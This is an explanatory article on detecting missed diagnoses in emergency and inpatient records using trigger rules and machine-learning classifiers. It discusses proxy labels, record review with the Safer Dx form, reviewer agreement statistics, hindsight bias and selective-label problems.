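# Flagging Diagnostic Errors in Hospital Records with Machine Learning: Reliability and Safety

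## What these systems look for and how hospitals use them

Hospitals use software to search their records for diagnoses that clinicians missed. Some of this software uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious sequences of events, and some uses classifiers, which are programs trained on past cases. Much of the work concerns emergency departments, where a clinician sees a patient for a few hours, often for the first time, and then either admits the patient or sends them home. When that decision is wrong, the patient often comes back, and the second visit appears in the record.

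In 2013 a 52-year-old man went to an emergency department with dizziness. The physicians judged the cause harmless and sent him home. Days later it turned out to be a stroke, which left him permanently disabled and unable to work or drive. A month later his brother went to a different emergency department with the same symptoms and was also told the cause was harmless. Remembering the first case, the family pressed for a closer look. The physicians found a stroke and treated it early, and the brother avoided disability. David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, describes both cases in the Armstrong Institute's *Common Symptoms, Uncommon Causes* (2016).

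The cause of dizziness is hard to diagnose. Seetge and Tarnutzer (2026) report in *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness* that stroke causes only 3.2 to 5.5% of emergency visits for dizziness or vertigo. The usual scan, computed tomography (CT), detects between 7 and 28.5% of strokes in these patients, so a scan that shows no stroke does little to rule one out.

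### Diagnostic error and missed opportunity

In 2015 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined diagnostic error as a failure to reach "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Researchers mostly use the term for the first kind of failure, in which clinicians missed a diagnosis, got it wrong or made it late.

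The patient-safety researcher Hardeep Singh developed the concept of a missed opportunity in diagnosis (MOD), which is narrower than the National Academies' definition of diagnostic error. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Singh co-wrote, compares the two definitions. A MOD exists when the evidence available at the time allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis, whether or not the patient came to harm. A diagnosis can therefore be late without a missed opportunity if the disease had not yet shown detectable signs. The National Academies also count a correct diagnosis that nobody tells the patient about as an error, but it is not a MOD.

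A published case shows the difference between a diagnostic error and a missed opportunity. *Posterior Inferior Cerebellar Infarct in a Younger Adult Male with Vertigo* (VanWagner, Doerr and Hernandez, 2017) describes a man in his late twenties who woke at four in the morning with vertigo, a headache and vomiting, and had trouble walking. Emergency physicians treated his nausea, recorded that his symptoms had resolved and discharged him. He returned at eleven that night, unable to walk without support, and a scan showed a stroke in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The first diagnosis was wrong, so this counts as an error. It is harder to say whether it was also a missed opportunity. He was young and examination showed no focal nerve damage. But he smoked, had untreated high blood pressure and had struggled to walk since waking, and VanWagner and colleagues conclude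 that sudden, severe unsteadiness calls for imaging even in a low-risk patient. A reviewer has to decide how much of this the physicians could have recognized at eight in the morning, when he was recorded as recovering.

### How common errors are

The most quoted estimates come from *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson, Badihian et al., 2022), a review of 279 studies commissioned from Johns Hopkins by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. The review estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, 2.0% end in preventable harm as a result, and 0.3% end in serious harm, meaning death or permanent disability. Across 130 million US visits a year, that amounts to 7.4 million errors and about 371,000 serious harms, including 250,000 deaths. The plausible range for serious harms was 142,000 to 909,000.

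Emergency physicians objected at once to the AHRQ report. In the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and eight other organisations called its conclusions misleading and pointed out that Spain and Switzerland, where some of the data originated, had no residency training in emergency medicine at the time. *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (ACEP Now, 2023) gave more detailed objections. The overall error rates are based on three studies with a total of 1,758 patients, and only one measured errors among patients whom the department had sent home. That study took place in Tenerife more than 15 years earlier and had 500 patients, half of them chosen because they had returned unexpectedly within 72 hours. It also counted a change of diagnosis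 between visits as an error, without a clinician reviewing the record to judge whether the first diagnosis could have been right. The emergency physician Robert Glatter told MDedge, in *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report*, that the report's figure for deaths was based on a single death in a Canadian department in 2004.

In their reply, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) conceded that the literature is imperfect and that the rates need confirmation. They also stressed that their rates resemble those in primary care and on hospital wards, and that accuracy varies widely between diseases and between hospitals, which suggests room to improve. The objection casts real doubt on the overall figure of 5.7%, and even more on the estimated death toll. It has less effect on the rates for single diseases, most of which come from US studies and range from 1.5% for heart attacks to 56%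 for spinal abscesses.

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, studied 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke and heart attack. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had seen the patient and sent them home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits had nothing to do with the later illness, so the team subtracted the rate at which comparable people had such a visit before a randomly chosen date (1.2%), which left 3.2%. They call these errors "potential" because they had insurance claims but no medical records. Their 3.2% is a share of admissions for dangerous conditions, while the review's 5.7% is a share of all visits, including those for minor injuries, so neither figure confirms or refutes the other.

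Two Swiss studies measured how often emergency department diagnoses later changed. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the diagnosis had changed materially within 14 days for 8.4% of 1,204 patients. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) reports discrepancies in 10.1% of 515 patients admitted from the emergency department to a medical ward. Both teams use the term "discrepancies" rather than "errors" because a diagnosis can change when the disease itself has changed.

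Dizziness is the clearest example of how much the method matters. Newman-Toker's 2016 article attributed 3 to 5% of dizziness visits to stroke and put the share of those strokes that were misdiagnosed at about 35%, which means a misdiagnosed stroke in between 1 and 2% of all dizziness visits. *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge* (Kerber, Sangha and colleagues, 2026) followed 77,315 people whom Californian emergency departments had sent home after dizziness. Only 94 of them, or 0.12%, were admitted to hospital with a stroke within 30 days. Some of those strokes were probably new events, because more than half were in the front part of the brain, which seldom causes dizziness. The roughly tenfold gap between the two rates may be partly due to mild strokes that did not lead to a hospital admission. The misdiagnosis rate may also be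 unreliable, as ACEP Now (2023) traced the review's figure for dizziness to 46 emergency cases from one Texas county.

### Why staff reports find few errors

Hospitals have long asked staff to report their own mistakes, but this works badly for diagnostic errors, partly because clinicians cannot report an error they never hear about. Of the 94 later strokes that Kerber and colleagues counted, 20 came to light only through insurance claims from hospitals outside the health system, so the staff who first saw those patients may well never have known. Shame also makes people slow to report errors. Khan and colleagues note that peers still tend to blame a diagnostic error on the individual physician's skill or intellect.

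The reports that do arrive give a skewed picture. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* (Hussain, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) analysed the national incident database for England and Wales, where a case counts as a diagnostic error only if the person reporting it classified it that way. Missed fractures top lists of reported errors because an X-ray proves them. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that US emergency departments miss fewer than 100,000 fractures a year but misdiagnose more than 800,000 benign inner-ear disorders. These disorders do not appear in any top ten drawn from incident reports or malpractice claims.

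### From reading records to training a classifier

Hospitals can also look for diagnostic errors through record review, in which a clinician reads the notes, test results and later course of a case and decides whether someone missed a diagnosis. Many reviewers use the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a form with 13 statements about the diagnostic process that the reviewer rates from 1 to 7. The first 12 cover matters such as the history and the examination, and the last is for the overall judgement. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025) counted a score of 5 or more on the last item as a missed opportunity and sent every score of 4 to a second reviewer.

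Review is slow and requires competent diagnosticians. The five children's emergency departments in that study had about 388,000 visits a year, too many to read, so the researchers first applied e-triggers. These are fixed rules, usually database queries, that pick out records with a suspicious pattern. The researchers used three: a return visit ending in admission within 10 days, a move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and death within 24 hours of the visit. Together they picked out about 8,600 records, but only a few per cent of those that clinicians checked contained a missed opportunity.

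The Safer Dx Trigger Tools Framework, a guide for health systems written by patient-safety researchers, describes how to build such a rule. A team chooses an error worth finding, agrees on exact criteria, locates the data, writes the query, reads a sample of the results, measures how often they are right, and revises the query. For example, to find possible lung cancers that nobody followed up after a chest X-ray, the rule might select every patient with a suspicious X-ray and no repeat imaging or biopsy within 30 days, leaving out people with known lung cancer or a terminal illness. Reading the results then reveals follow-up that the query missed, such as a biopsy at another hospital.

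Developers write an e-trigger by hand but fit a classifier to example records, each with features and a label. The features are the recorded facts the classifier may use, such as age, pulse, main complaint, number of visits in the past year, and perhaps words from the notes. The label marks the record as error or no error, and ideally it comes from record review. Because review is expensive, many developers instead use a proxy label, an event already in the data such as a later admission. An algorithm uses these training data to work out how to combine the features into a score, and the hospital flags every record whose score passes a chosen threshold. The developer measures performance only on separate test data, because a classifier can do very well on the records it was trained on and badly on new ones.

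### Searching the past and warning in the present

A hospital can use such a system in two different ways. It can search past visits and send the flagged ones to its safety staff for review, so that the department learns from them. Or it can run the system while the patient is still in the department and warn the clinician before discharge.

A search of past records can use everything that happened after the visit, including a return visit, while a warning before discharge can use only what the physicians had at the time. A search would have found the man with the stroke easily, since he came back within days. A warning would have had to rely on his age, 52, his dizziness, and whatever else his physicians had measured and written down. If a classifier does well in searches because it uses data on who returned, that result is no evidence that it would work before discharge. Wrong flags also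 have different consequences. In a search, a reviewer loses some reading time, while at the bedside a patient who is well may get a needless scan or a longer stay.

Three events that stand in for errors are easy to confuse. A return visit is any new arrival at an emergency department after an earlier visit. Reviewers judging the earlier visit for error call it the index visit. An admission after discharge is a hospital admission soon after an emergency department sent the patient home. A readmission is, strictly, a new admission soon after an inpatient stay, but some papers also use the word for an admission after an emergency visit.

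None of the three is an error in itself. Mahajan and colleagues set aside flagged children whose colds had turned into bronchiolitis, a chest infection, or who had returned for unrelated reasons. People with many chronic illnesses are likely to return whatever the clinician did, and if a classifier has learned only to recognise such people, its flags will reveal little about whether a diagnosis was wrong.

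### Measuring how well a system works

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier over 1,000 visits, 10 of which contain a diagnostic error. The classifier flags 50 records, 8 of them correctly. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system checks 1,000 records, 10 of which contain a diagnostic error, and flags 50, including 8 of those 10. Sensitivity is the share of records with errors that the system flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of error-free records that it leaves unflagged, 948 of 990, or about 96%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 50, or 16%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged records that are free of error, 948 of 950, or 99.8%.

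The last figure sounds impressive but means little, because a system that flagged nothing would also reach 99%. The reviewer notices the PPV, because five of every six flags are wrong. Even so, the reviewer reads about six records to find one error, compared with a hundred in a random sample.

All four numbers change with the threshold, so developers often quote the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen error-free record, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUC can still have a low PPV. Marcin and colleagues tested a program that measures how far apart the codes of the first and later diagnoses lie in the International Classification of Diseases. Its AUC was 0.94 to 0.95. At the most sensitive threshold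 it caught all 101 discrepancies, but 162 of its 263 flags were wrong. At the strictest threshold that still flagged anything, PPV rose to 57% and sensitivity fell to 14%. Discrepancies were fairly common in that group, at 8.4%. If errors occurred in 1% of visits, as in the table, the most sensitive threshold would give a PPV of about 6%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

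## Deciding what counts as a diagnostic error in the training data

The measures above require knowing which records contain an error. Researchers determine this either from a proxy label or by record review. Proxy labels take almost no work to produce and cover millions of visits, whereas physicians can read a few hundred records, or a few thousand if the team is large.

The definition of a diagnostic error in the training data determines what the classifier can learn. If the label is admission within ten days, even a perfect classifier will only predict admissions. Admissions and missed diagnoses often don't coincide, so a hospital that treats the classifier's flags as missed diagnoses will often be wrong.

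### Returns without errors, and errors without returns

Patients come back for many reasons. Besides the worsening colds and unrelated complaints already mentioned, Mahajan and colleagues set aside visits for mental health problems and records included because of an error in the database query. Some returns are planned. A physician who suspects early appendicitis but cannot confirm it may send the patient home overnight and ask to see them again in the morning, which is good practice. Other patients refuse admission, go home and then change their minds. In a table of dates and destinations, all these cases appear as a visit, a discharge and an admission.

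A diagnostic error does not always bring the patient back to the hospital. Many illnesses get better even when the diagnosis is wrong. A patient may die at home, or go to a different hospital, as some of the people with later strokes did in the Californian dizziness study. On hospital wards, the team often corrects the mistake before the patient leaves. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, describe a patient with a fever and a red, swollen leg whom physicians treated for a skin infection. Overnight the patient's blood pressure fell, and the team suspected a clot in the lungs. The patient actually had necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, and surgeons operated the next morning. The reviewers classed this as a delayed diagnosis with moderate harm, but a count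 of readmissions would not normally include it.

The same study directly tests readmission as a label, because its sample was not limited to readmitted patients. The team took adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in the Bern area in 2022, put them in random order, and had two internists read the records until they had found at least 50 patients with an error. They stopped at 347 patients, 52 of them with an error. Within 30 days, 19.2% of the patients with an error were readmitted, compared with 16.3% of the others.

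| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Not readmitted | 42 | 247 | 289 |
| Total | 52 | 295 | 347 |

Using readmission as the label for diagnostic error would have identified 10 of the 52 errors, a sensitivity of 19%. It would have marked 58 records, 48 of which had no error, giving a positive predictive value (PPV) of 17%. Picking patients at random would have given a PPV of 15%.

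The p-value for the difference was 0.75, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. But the numbers are small, and a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere between 9 percentage points in one direction and 14 in the other, so a real link is still possible. The researchers could also see follow-up only in their own hospitals. The patients were on wards, where physicians had watched them for days, so the result may not apply to people sent home from an emergency department after a few hours.

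Other recorded events were more strongly associated with errors. Patients with an error stayed a median of 12.5 days, compared with 5 days for the rest, and 21.2% of them needed intermediate or intensive care, compared with 9.8%. These events are also hard to interpret. The error led directly to the transfer to higher-level care in only 4 of 11 cases, and a long stay can cause errors as well as result from them, since each extra day is another chance to make one.

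### How many triggered records contain an error

Most studies first apply an e-trigger and then have physicians review the records it flags. The resulting PPV is also the share of positive labels that would be correct if a developer used the trigger as a proxy label.

The largest exercise of this kind covered 1,321 sites of the US Veterans Affairs health system. Researchers wrote six triggers for visits after which the patient went home, and physicians read at least 100 randomly chosen records for each trigger. The last column of the table below multiplies the share of errors by the number of records.

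| Trigger | Records picked out | Share with a missed opportunity | Errors this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal test result without follow-up | 2,090 | 52.4% | about 1,100 |
| High-risk stroke | 203 | 47.0% | about 95 |
| High-risk abdominal pain | 170 | 25.8% | about 45 |
| Unexpected return to hospital | 14,879 | 23.0% | about 3,400 |
| Symptom followed by a related disease | 1,981 | 18.0% | about 360 |
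| Unexpected return to the emergency department | 116,785 | 11.0% | about 12,800 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the stroke trigger covered five years of visits and the others one or two. Even so, a narrow trigger is clearly right more often, about half the time, but finds very few errors. By estimate, the broadest trigger finds more errors than the other five combined, but it also flags some 104,000 records that contain none. A developer who wants a large training set will be drawn to the broadest trigger, but about nine in ten of its positive labels will be wrong.

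Children's hospitals report lower yields. Mahajan and colleagues found errors in 76 of 2,937 triggered records (2.6%). They found 60 errors in 1,996 return visits that ended in admission (3.0%), 16 in 829 early transfers to intensive care (1.9%), and none in 112 deaths within 24 hours. They had expected 182 errors based on earlier research. Their method may explain part of the shortfall, because a single physician first skimmed each record and set aside 95% of them as very unlikely to contain an error. The other 151 records got a full review, and half of them contained an error. Any error missed in the first pass counts as a correct diagnosis.

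Lam, Dominguez and colleagues (2022), in *Use of e-triggers to identify diagnostic errors in the paediatric ED*, used a trigger that flagged 1,915 children in Colorado who had an unplanned admission within 14 days of an emergency visit. They compared the diagnosis at the first visit with the one at discharge from hospital and kept the 453 cases in which the two were different but possibly related diseases. Reviewers found errors in 92 of them, which is 20.3% of the cases that passed the comparison and 4.8% of all triggered cases. Staff had reported only 6 of the 92 through the hospital's existing channels. Ahn, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of diagnostic errors on adverse outcomes*, used a narrower trigger, a return to the emergency department within a week with a repeat CT or MRI scan. Of 1,054 such visits, 231 (22%) followed an error in the first imaging.

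Readmission after an inpatient stay is no better a marker of diagnostic error than a return to the emergency department. At one American academic hospital, physicians reviewed 376 unplanned readmissions within seven days and found a diagnostic error in the original stay in 21 of them, or 5.6%. These 21 patients had fewer chronic illnesses than the others. The difference may be due to chance in so small a group, but it fits the suspicion that people with several long-term diseases come back for reasons unrelated to diagnosis.

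That figure looks odd beside the Bern study. Reviewers found errors in 5.6% of patients readmitted within a week but in 15% of unselected patients. If readmission pointed to errors, the readmitted patients should have had the higher rate. The reviewers probably applied different standards. Marx and colleagues counted a missed opportunity even when nobody ever reached a final diagnosis, and they note that an American team using similar methods found errors in only 7% of medical inpatients. The standard can shift even within one study. The five children's hospitals used the same form and training, but their yields ranged from 0.6% to 4.4%. Yields from different studies are therefore a poor basis for choosing between triggers.

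Researchers can adjust a proxy to account for coincidence, but only in the aggregate. Lin and colleagues subtracted about a quarter of the visits as coincidental, but insurance claims do not show which visits those were. The correction is good enough for estimating a national rate, but it does not help train a classifier, which needs a label for each visit.

### Using a changed diagnosis as the label

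A change of diagnosis is closer to a diagnostic error than a return visit is, because it at least concerns the diagnosis. The program that Marcin and colleagues tested arranges disease codes in a tree, from broad chapters down to single conditions, and counts the steps between the first diagnosis and the later one. Two forms of high blood pressure are a few steps apart, while a heart disease and a lung disease are many steps apart. At its most sensitive setting, the program flags any pair two or more steps apart.

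Of the 162 wrong flags at that setting, 88 were cases where the later diagnosis was a more precise version of the first. In another 60, the patient had developed a complication that nobody could have foreseen at discharge. Only the remaining 14 were true mistakes by the program, which flagged two names for the same thing. A hospital could filter out some of the flags for more precise diagnoses by rule. Complications are harder to filter out, because a new disease and a missed one can produce the same pair of codes.

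The reported accuracy also somewhat overstates how well the method works. For 303 of the 1,204 patients there was no later hospital stay or documented follow-up, and the researchers assumed that their diagnosis had not changed. If the program flagged none of these patients, excluding them raises the share of unchanged diagnoses that it wrongly flags from 15% to about 20%. Physicians also assigned the codes specifically for the research, and billing codes may be less exact. A more basic problem is that if the second physician repeats the first one's mistake, the codes match and the diagnosis is labeled correct.

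Several signals together identify diagnostic errors better than any single one. In the trial that supplied these patients, the researchers combined a changed diagnosis, a return visit, unexpected medical care and death into one score. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 54% of the patients with a positive score and 4% of the others. The trial deliberately recruited people who are hard to diagnose, so both figures would probably be lower in an ordinary department.

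### Reviewing records with the Safer Dx form

Physicians who review records for errors often disagree, even after long training. Singh and his collaborators had this problem in an earlier study of primary care, and wrote the Safer Dx Instrument to make reviewers assess the diagnostic process before deciding whether there was an error. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) describes the original version, which had 11 statements about the process and a twelfth that the episode contained a diagnostic error. Reviewers rated, for example, whether the patient's history pointed to another diagnosis that the clinician had not considered, whether anyone had acted on warning signs, and whether the initial list of possible diagnoses included the final one. Their rating of the twelfth statement becomes the label in the training data.

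To test the form, one physician applied it to 389 records from the earlier study without knowing the earlier verdicts. At least two of the earlier reviewers had found an error in 129 of these records. The physician agreed on 71% of those 129 and on 90% of the rest, rejecting about 38 of the earlier errors and adding about 26 new ones. This comparison can't establish who was right, because the earlier verdicts were also opinions. A second physician then read 30 of the records and agreed with the first on 25 and with the earlier study on 22.

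The revised version, now the usual one, reverses the scale, so on the final statement, strong agreement that there was an error is scored 7 instead of 1. A hospital that pools old and new reviews without noticing the change will label errors as correct diagnoses. Teams also use different cutoffs. A score of 3 meant "no error" to Mahajan's reviewers and "unsure" to the reviewers in Bern, who took such cases to senior colleagues. Some versions cover a single condition, such as Safer Stroke Dx, which AHRQ describes as yielding accurate results.

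### Hindsight

Reviewers usually know how the case ended, which changes how they see its early stages. Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, which makes people think an outcome was easier to predict than it was, from outcome bias, which makes them judge a decision by its result.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured outcome and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency physicians. Each judged the care in four short case descriptions, reading a randomly chosen version that ended well, ended badly or stopped before the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of those who read no outcome judged the care adequate, as did 88% of those who read a good outcome. Only 44% of those who read a bad outcome judged the same care adequate. They also put the likelihood of that outcome at 32%,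 compared with 15% among those who read no outcome. Experience did not protect physicians from these biases. Results were similar for an injury and a case of chest pain, but a headache case with excellent care did not show the effect.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervising physicians marked the diagnostic reasoning of residents, who are doctors in specialist training. In every case the resident had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. One resident, for instance, treated breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a clot in the lungs. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient deteriorated, and the pass mark in the Netherlands is 6. The supervisors marked the cases again after writing their feedback, and their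 scores did not change.

Reviewers find too many errors when the outcome was bad and overlook real ones when the patient came to no harm. This bias matters a great deal for training data because e-triggers select patients with bad outcomes. If reviewers lean towards "error" whenever a patient came back and needed admission, the reviewed label partly reproduces the proxy label, and a classifier trained on it will partly learn to predict who returned.

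The Safer Dx form does not remove hindsight bias, and reviewers cannot rate several statements on the original version without knowing the final diagnosis. Marx and colleagues had their reviewers read each record in the order in which it was written, which should reduce the bias. A stricter method is to show reviewers only what the record contained at discharge, have them write down a first judgement, and then show them the rest. Reviewers can also be too lenient. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that even experienced physicians are reluctant to record an error against a colleague, and suggest this as one reason why yields varied so much between hospitals.

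### How far reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.65 for Lam's reviewers, 0.62 for the reviewers of seven-day readmissions, and 0.4 for Marcin's reviewers. In Bern, the two internists agreed on 299 of 347 patients, or 86.2%. Their agreement looks mediocre by kappa, at 0.43, but excellent by another statistic, Gwet's AC1, at 0.84.

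The two statistics differ only in how they estimate agreement by chance. To simplify the Bern figures, suppose "unsure" counts as "no error" and the 48 disagreements split evenly between the reviewers. Each reviewer then called 42 of the 347 cases errors, or 12.1%. As *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) explains, kappa uses each reviewer's own rates to calculate how often two people choosing at random at those rates would agree. Here they would agree 78.7% of the time (0.121² + 0.879²). The reviewers agreed on 299 cases, or 86.2%, which is 7.5 points above chance out of a possible 21.3, so kappa is 0.35.

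AC1 assumes that people agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they seldom need to guess when nearly every record plainly belongs to one class. With two classes, its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.121 × 0.879, or 21.3%. The reviewers agreed 86.2% of the time, which is 64.9 points above chance out of a possible 78.7, so AC1 is 0.82. The published values are slightly higher, probably because the researchers kept "unsure" as a third answer. If half the patients had had errors and the reviewers had still agreed 86.2% of the time, both statistics would have been 0.72, and the gap between them widens as errors become rarer.

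Statisticians call the low value the kappa paradox, and Marx and colleagues prefer AC1 because of it. They also cite the common rule that agreement above 0.8 is almost perfect. That rule was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1. The reason is that AC1 can be high even when raters are guessing. If two people each called a random 10% of cases errors without opening a record, they would agree on about 82% of cases, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78.

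The more useful figure for training a classifier is that, in the simplified version, when one reviewer in Bern called a case an error, the other agreed 43% of the time. Both reviewers independently called only 18 cases errors, but the final count was 52. Of the other 34, 32 were disputed cases that the team ruled to be errors after discussion. (The total reaches 52 only if the two cases that both reviewers called "unsure" also became errors, although the paper has them as non-errors.) About two-thirds of the positive labels therefore depended on discussion. They may well be correct, as a second reader often notices what the first one missed. But a team with different senior physicians could easily have produced a different set, and a classifier trained on these labels cannot be more reliable than they are.

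### Conditions nobody tested for

Recorded labels have a further weakness, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A hospital records a heart attack only if somebody tests for one. If a physician sends a patient with a heart attack home untested, the patient's record looks the same as that of someone who did not have one. A classifier trained on these records learns that the kinds of patients physicians do not test do not have heart attacks, so it misses the errors it is meant to find.

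Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to estimate each emergency patient's probability of a heart attack and compared its estimates with physicians' testing decisions. They found that physicians made mistakes in both directions, testing many patients whose risk was predictably low and leaving others untested whose risk was predictably high. Their evidence suggests that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

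Physicians may have had good reason not to test, because they know things that never reach the record, such as how ill the patient looks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer answer this objection in two ways. First, the untested high-risk patients went on to suffer serious events, including death. If the physicians had been using better private information, those patients should have done well. Second, they used differences between shifts as a natural experiment. Some shifts test more than others, and patients do not choose their shift, so similar patients get different amounts of testing more or less by accident. Comparing these patients led to the same conclusion.

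This does not fully solve the problem, because later events are recorded labels too. If an untested patient has a second, milder heart attack at home, the records still will not show it. The choice of variable is also open. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a presentation of their work, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask whether a model of heart attacks should predict the result of a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a pattern on the electrocardiogram. Each gives a somewhat different set of patients.

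Selective labels can also be unfair. In another part of the Dutch experiment, Plaum and colleagues described a patient with abdominal pain to physicians and varied the medical history at random. When the history included a functional disorder such as irritable bowel syndrome, 75% of physicians ordered an ultrasound to check for appendicitis, compared with 94% when it did not. If physicians do the same in real departments, missed appendicitis will be under-recorded in the patients they are most likely to dismiss. In Bern, patients with a neurocognitive or psychiatric disorder had about twice the odds of a diagnostic error. Reviewers could find those errors because they read the notes, but labels taken from test results might have missed them.

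The best-known case of a proxy going wrong in this way is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and other researchers examined in 2019. It was meant to find the sickest people, but its label was the cost of their treatment. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier. Admission after discharge has a similar problem as a label, because it depends on whether patients can get to a hospital and whether someone there decides to admit them, as well as on how ill they are.

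### Choosing and auditing a label

Every label needs checking before use, and each hospital has to check its own because yields vary so much between hospitals. AHRQ's *Measure Dx* (2022) is a general guide to finding and reviewing diagnostic errors. For a classifier, a hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Write down what counts as an error and which moment the reviewer is judging, normally the discharge from the index visit. Decide now whether a wrong diagnosis that nobody could have avoided counts.

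2. List the recorded events that could stand in for it and choose the narrowest that still gives enough cases. Take out planned returns and obviously unrelated complaints, and compare the first and later diagnoses, which quadrupled the yield in Colorado.

3. Draw a random sample of records with the event and another of records without it. The second sample is the one that people skip. For *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (2025), reviewers read the records of patients who had died, gone to intensive care or had a complicated course, and also of patients with none of these, taking more from the high-risk groups and correcting for it afterwards.

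4. Make the second sample large. When Mahajan, Bellolio and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying diagnostic errors in the emergency department using trigger-based strategies*, read 34 untriggered records closely and found no errors, that was still compatible with a true rate of 8 or 9%. Reading 300 without finding one brings the limit down to about 1%.

5. Have two physicians read each record independently, first without anything that happened after discharge. Keep their original scores as well as the final verdict, so that the developer can later leave out doubtful cases or give them less weight.

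6. Report the raw counts of agreement and disagreement alongside any statistic, and the share of one reviewer's errors that the other also found.

7. Work out the proxy's PPV and sensitivity from the two samples, separately for each hospital and for the groups of patients whom physicians may test less.

The sensitivity in the last step is often surprisingly low. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 visits are followed by an admission. If 5% of those 4,000 visits contain an error and 0.5% of the other 96,000 do, the proxy catches 200 errors and misses 480, or about 70% of the total. A hospital with a result like this can still use the proxy to predict admissions, provided it calls the output a risk of admission. To find missed diagnoses, it will have to pay physicians to read records.

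## Predicting admission after an emergency visit from past visits

Admissions are easy to count, so researchers have built many models that predict them. Hong, Polgreen and Segre (2024), in *Predicting Elevated Risk of Hospitalization Following Emergency Department Discharges*, trained a model on a year of Californian billing records to estimate the chance that an adult sent home from an emergency department would be admitted to a hospital within 3, 7 or 14 days. They counted every such admission as a diagnostic error. The model's AUC was about 0.81, which is high for this kind of prediction.

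### Linking one patient's visits

Hong and colleagues used two 2009 California files from the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP), a family of databases that AHRQ assembles from state hospital data. One file holds inpatient stays, and the other holds emergency visits that did not end in admission to the same hospital. Each visit is a separate record without a name, so the researchers needed a way to identify records from the same person.

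HCUP's *User Guide* (2024) describes how HCUP links visits by the same patient. HCUP gives one number to all records that share the state's anonymous patient number, a date of birth and a sex. It also picks a random start date for each person and stores the number of days from that date to each visit. If a woman's emergency visit has the value 605 and her admission has 611, six days passed between them. HCUP can link a patient's visits to different hospitals this way, which is the main advantage of state data over a single hospital's records.

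HCUP assigns no number when any of the three details is missing. It also assigns none when more than 40 visits in a year share the same details, since several people are then probably using one identity. This limit also excludes a few real patients who come to hospital almost every week.

Hong and colleagues started with 9,875,973 emergency visits. They removed those without a linking number, those by children, and those by women who had a pregnancy-related main diagnosis at any visit that year. That left 5,487,722 visits, or 56%. Leaving out children made sense because the linking often fails for them. In 15 states that HCUP checked, the median share of records with a number was 73% for ages 1 to 17 and at least 96% for adults. The pregnancy rule is harder to defend because it removes ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening condition that physicians can miss. A hospital also could not apply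 the rule to a patient in March, because it depends on diagnoses through December.

### What counted as an error

Hong and colleagues labeled a visit as a diagnostic error if the patient was admitted to the hospital within the window for any reason except mental illness, which accounted for a disproportionate number of admissions. Nobody checked the labels by reading the records. The mental illness codes also cover delirium and dementia, so an older patient whose missed infection led to an admission for delirium would count as correctly diagnosed.

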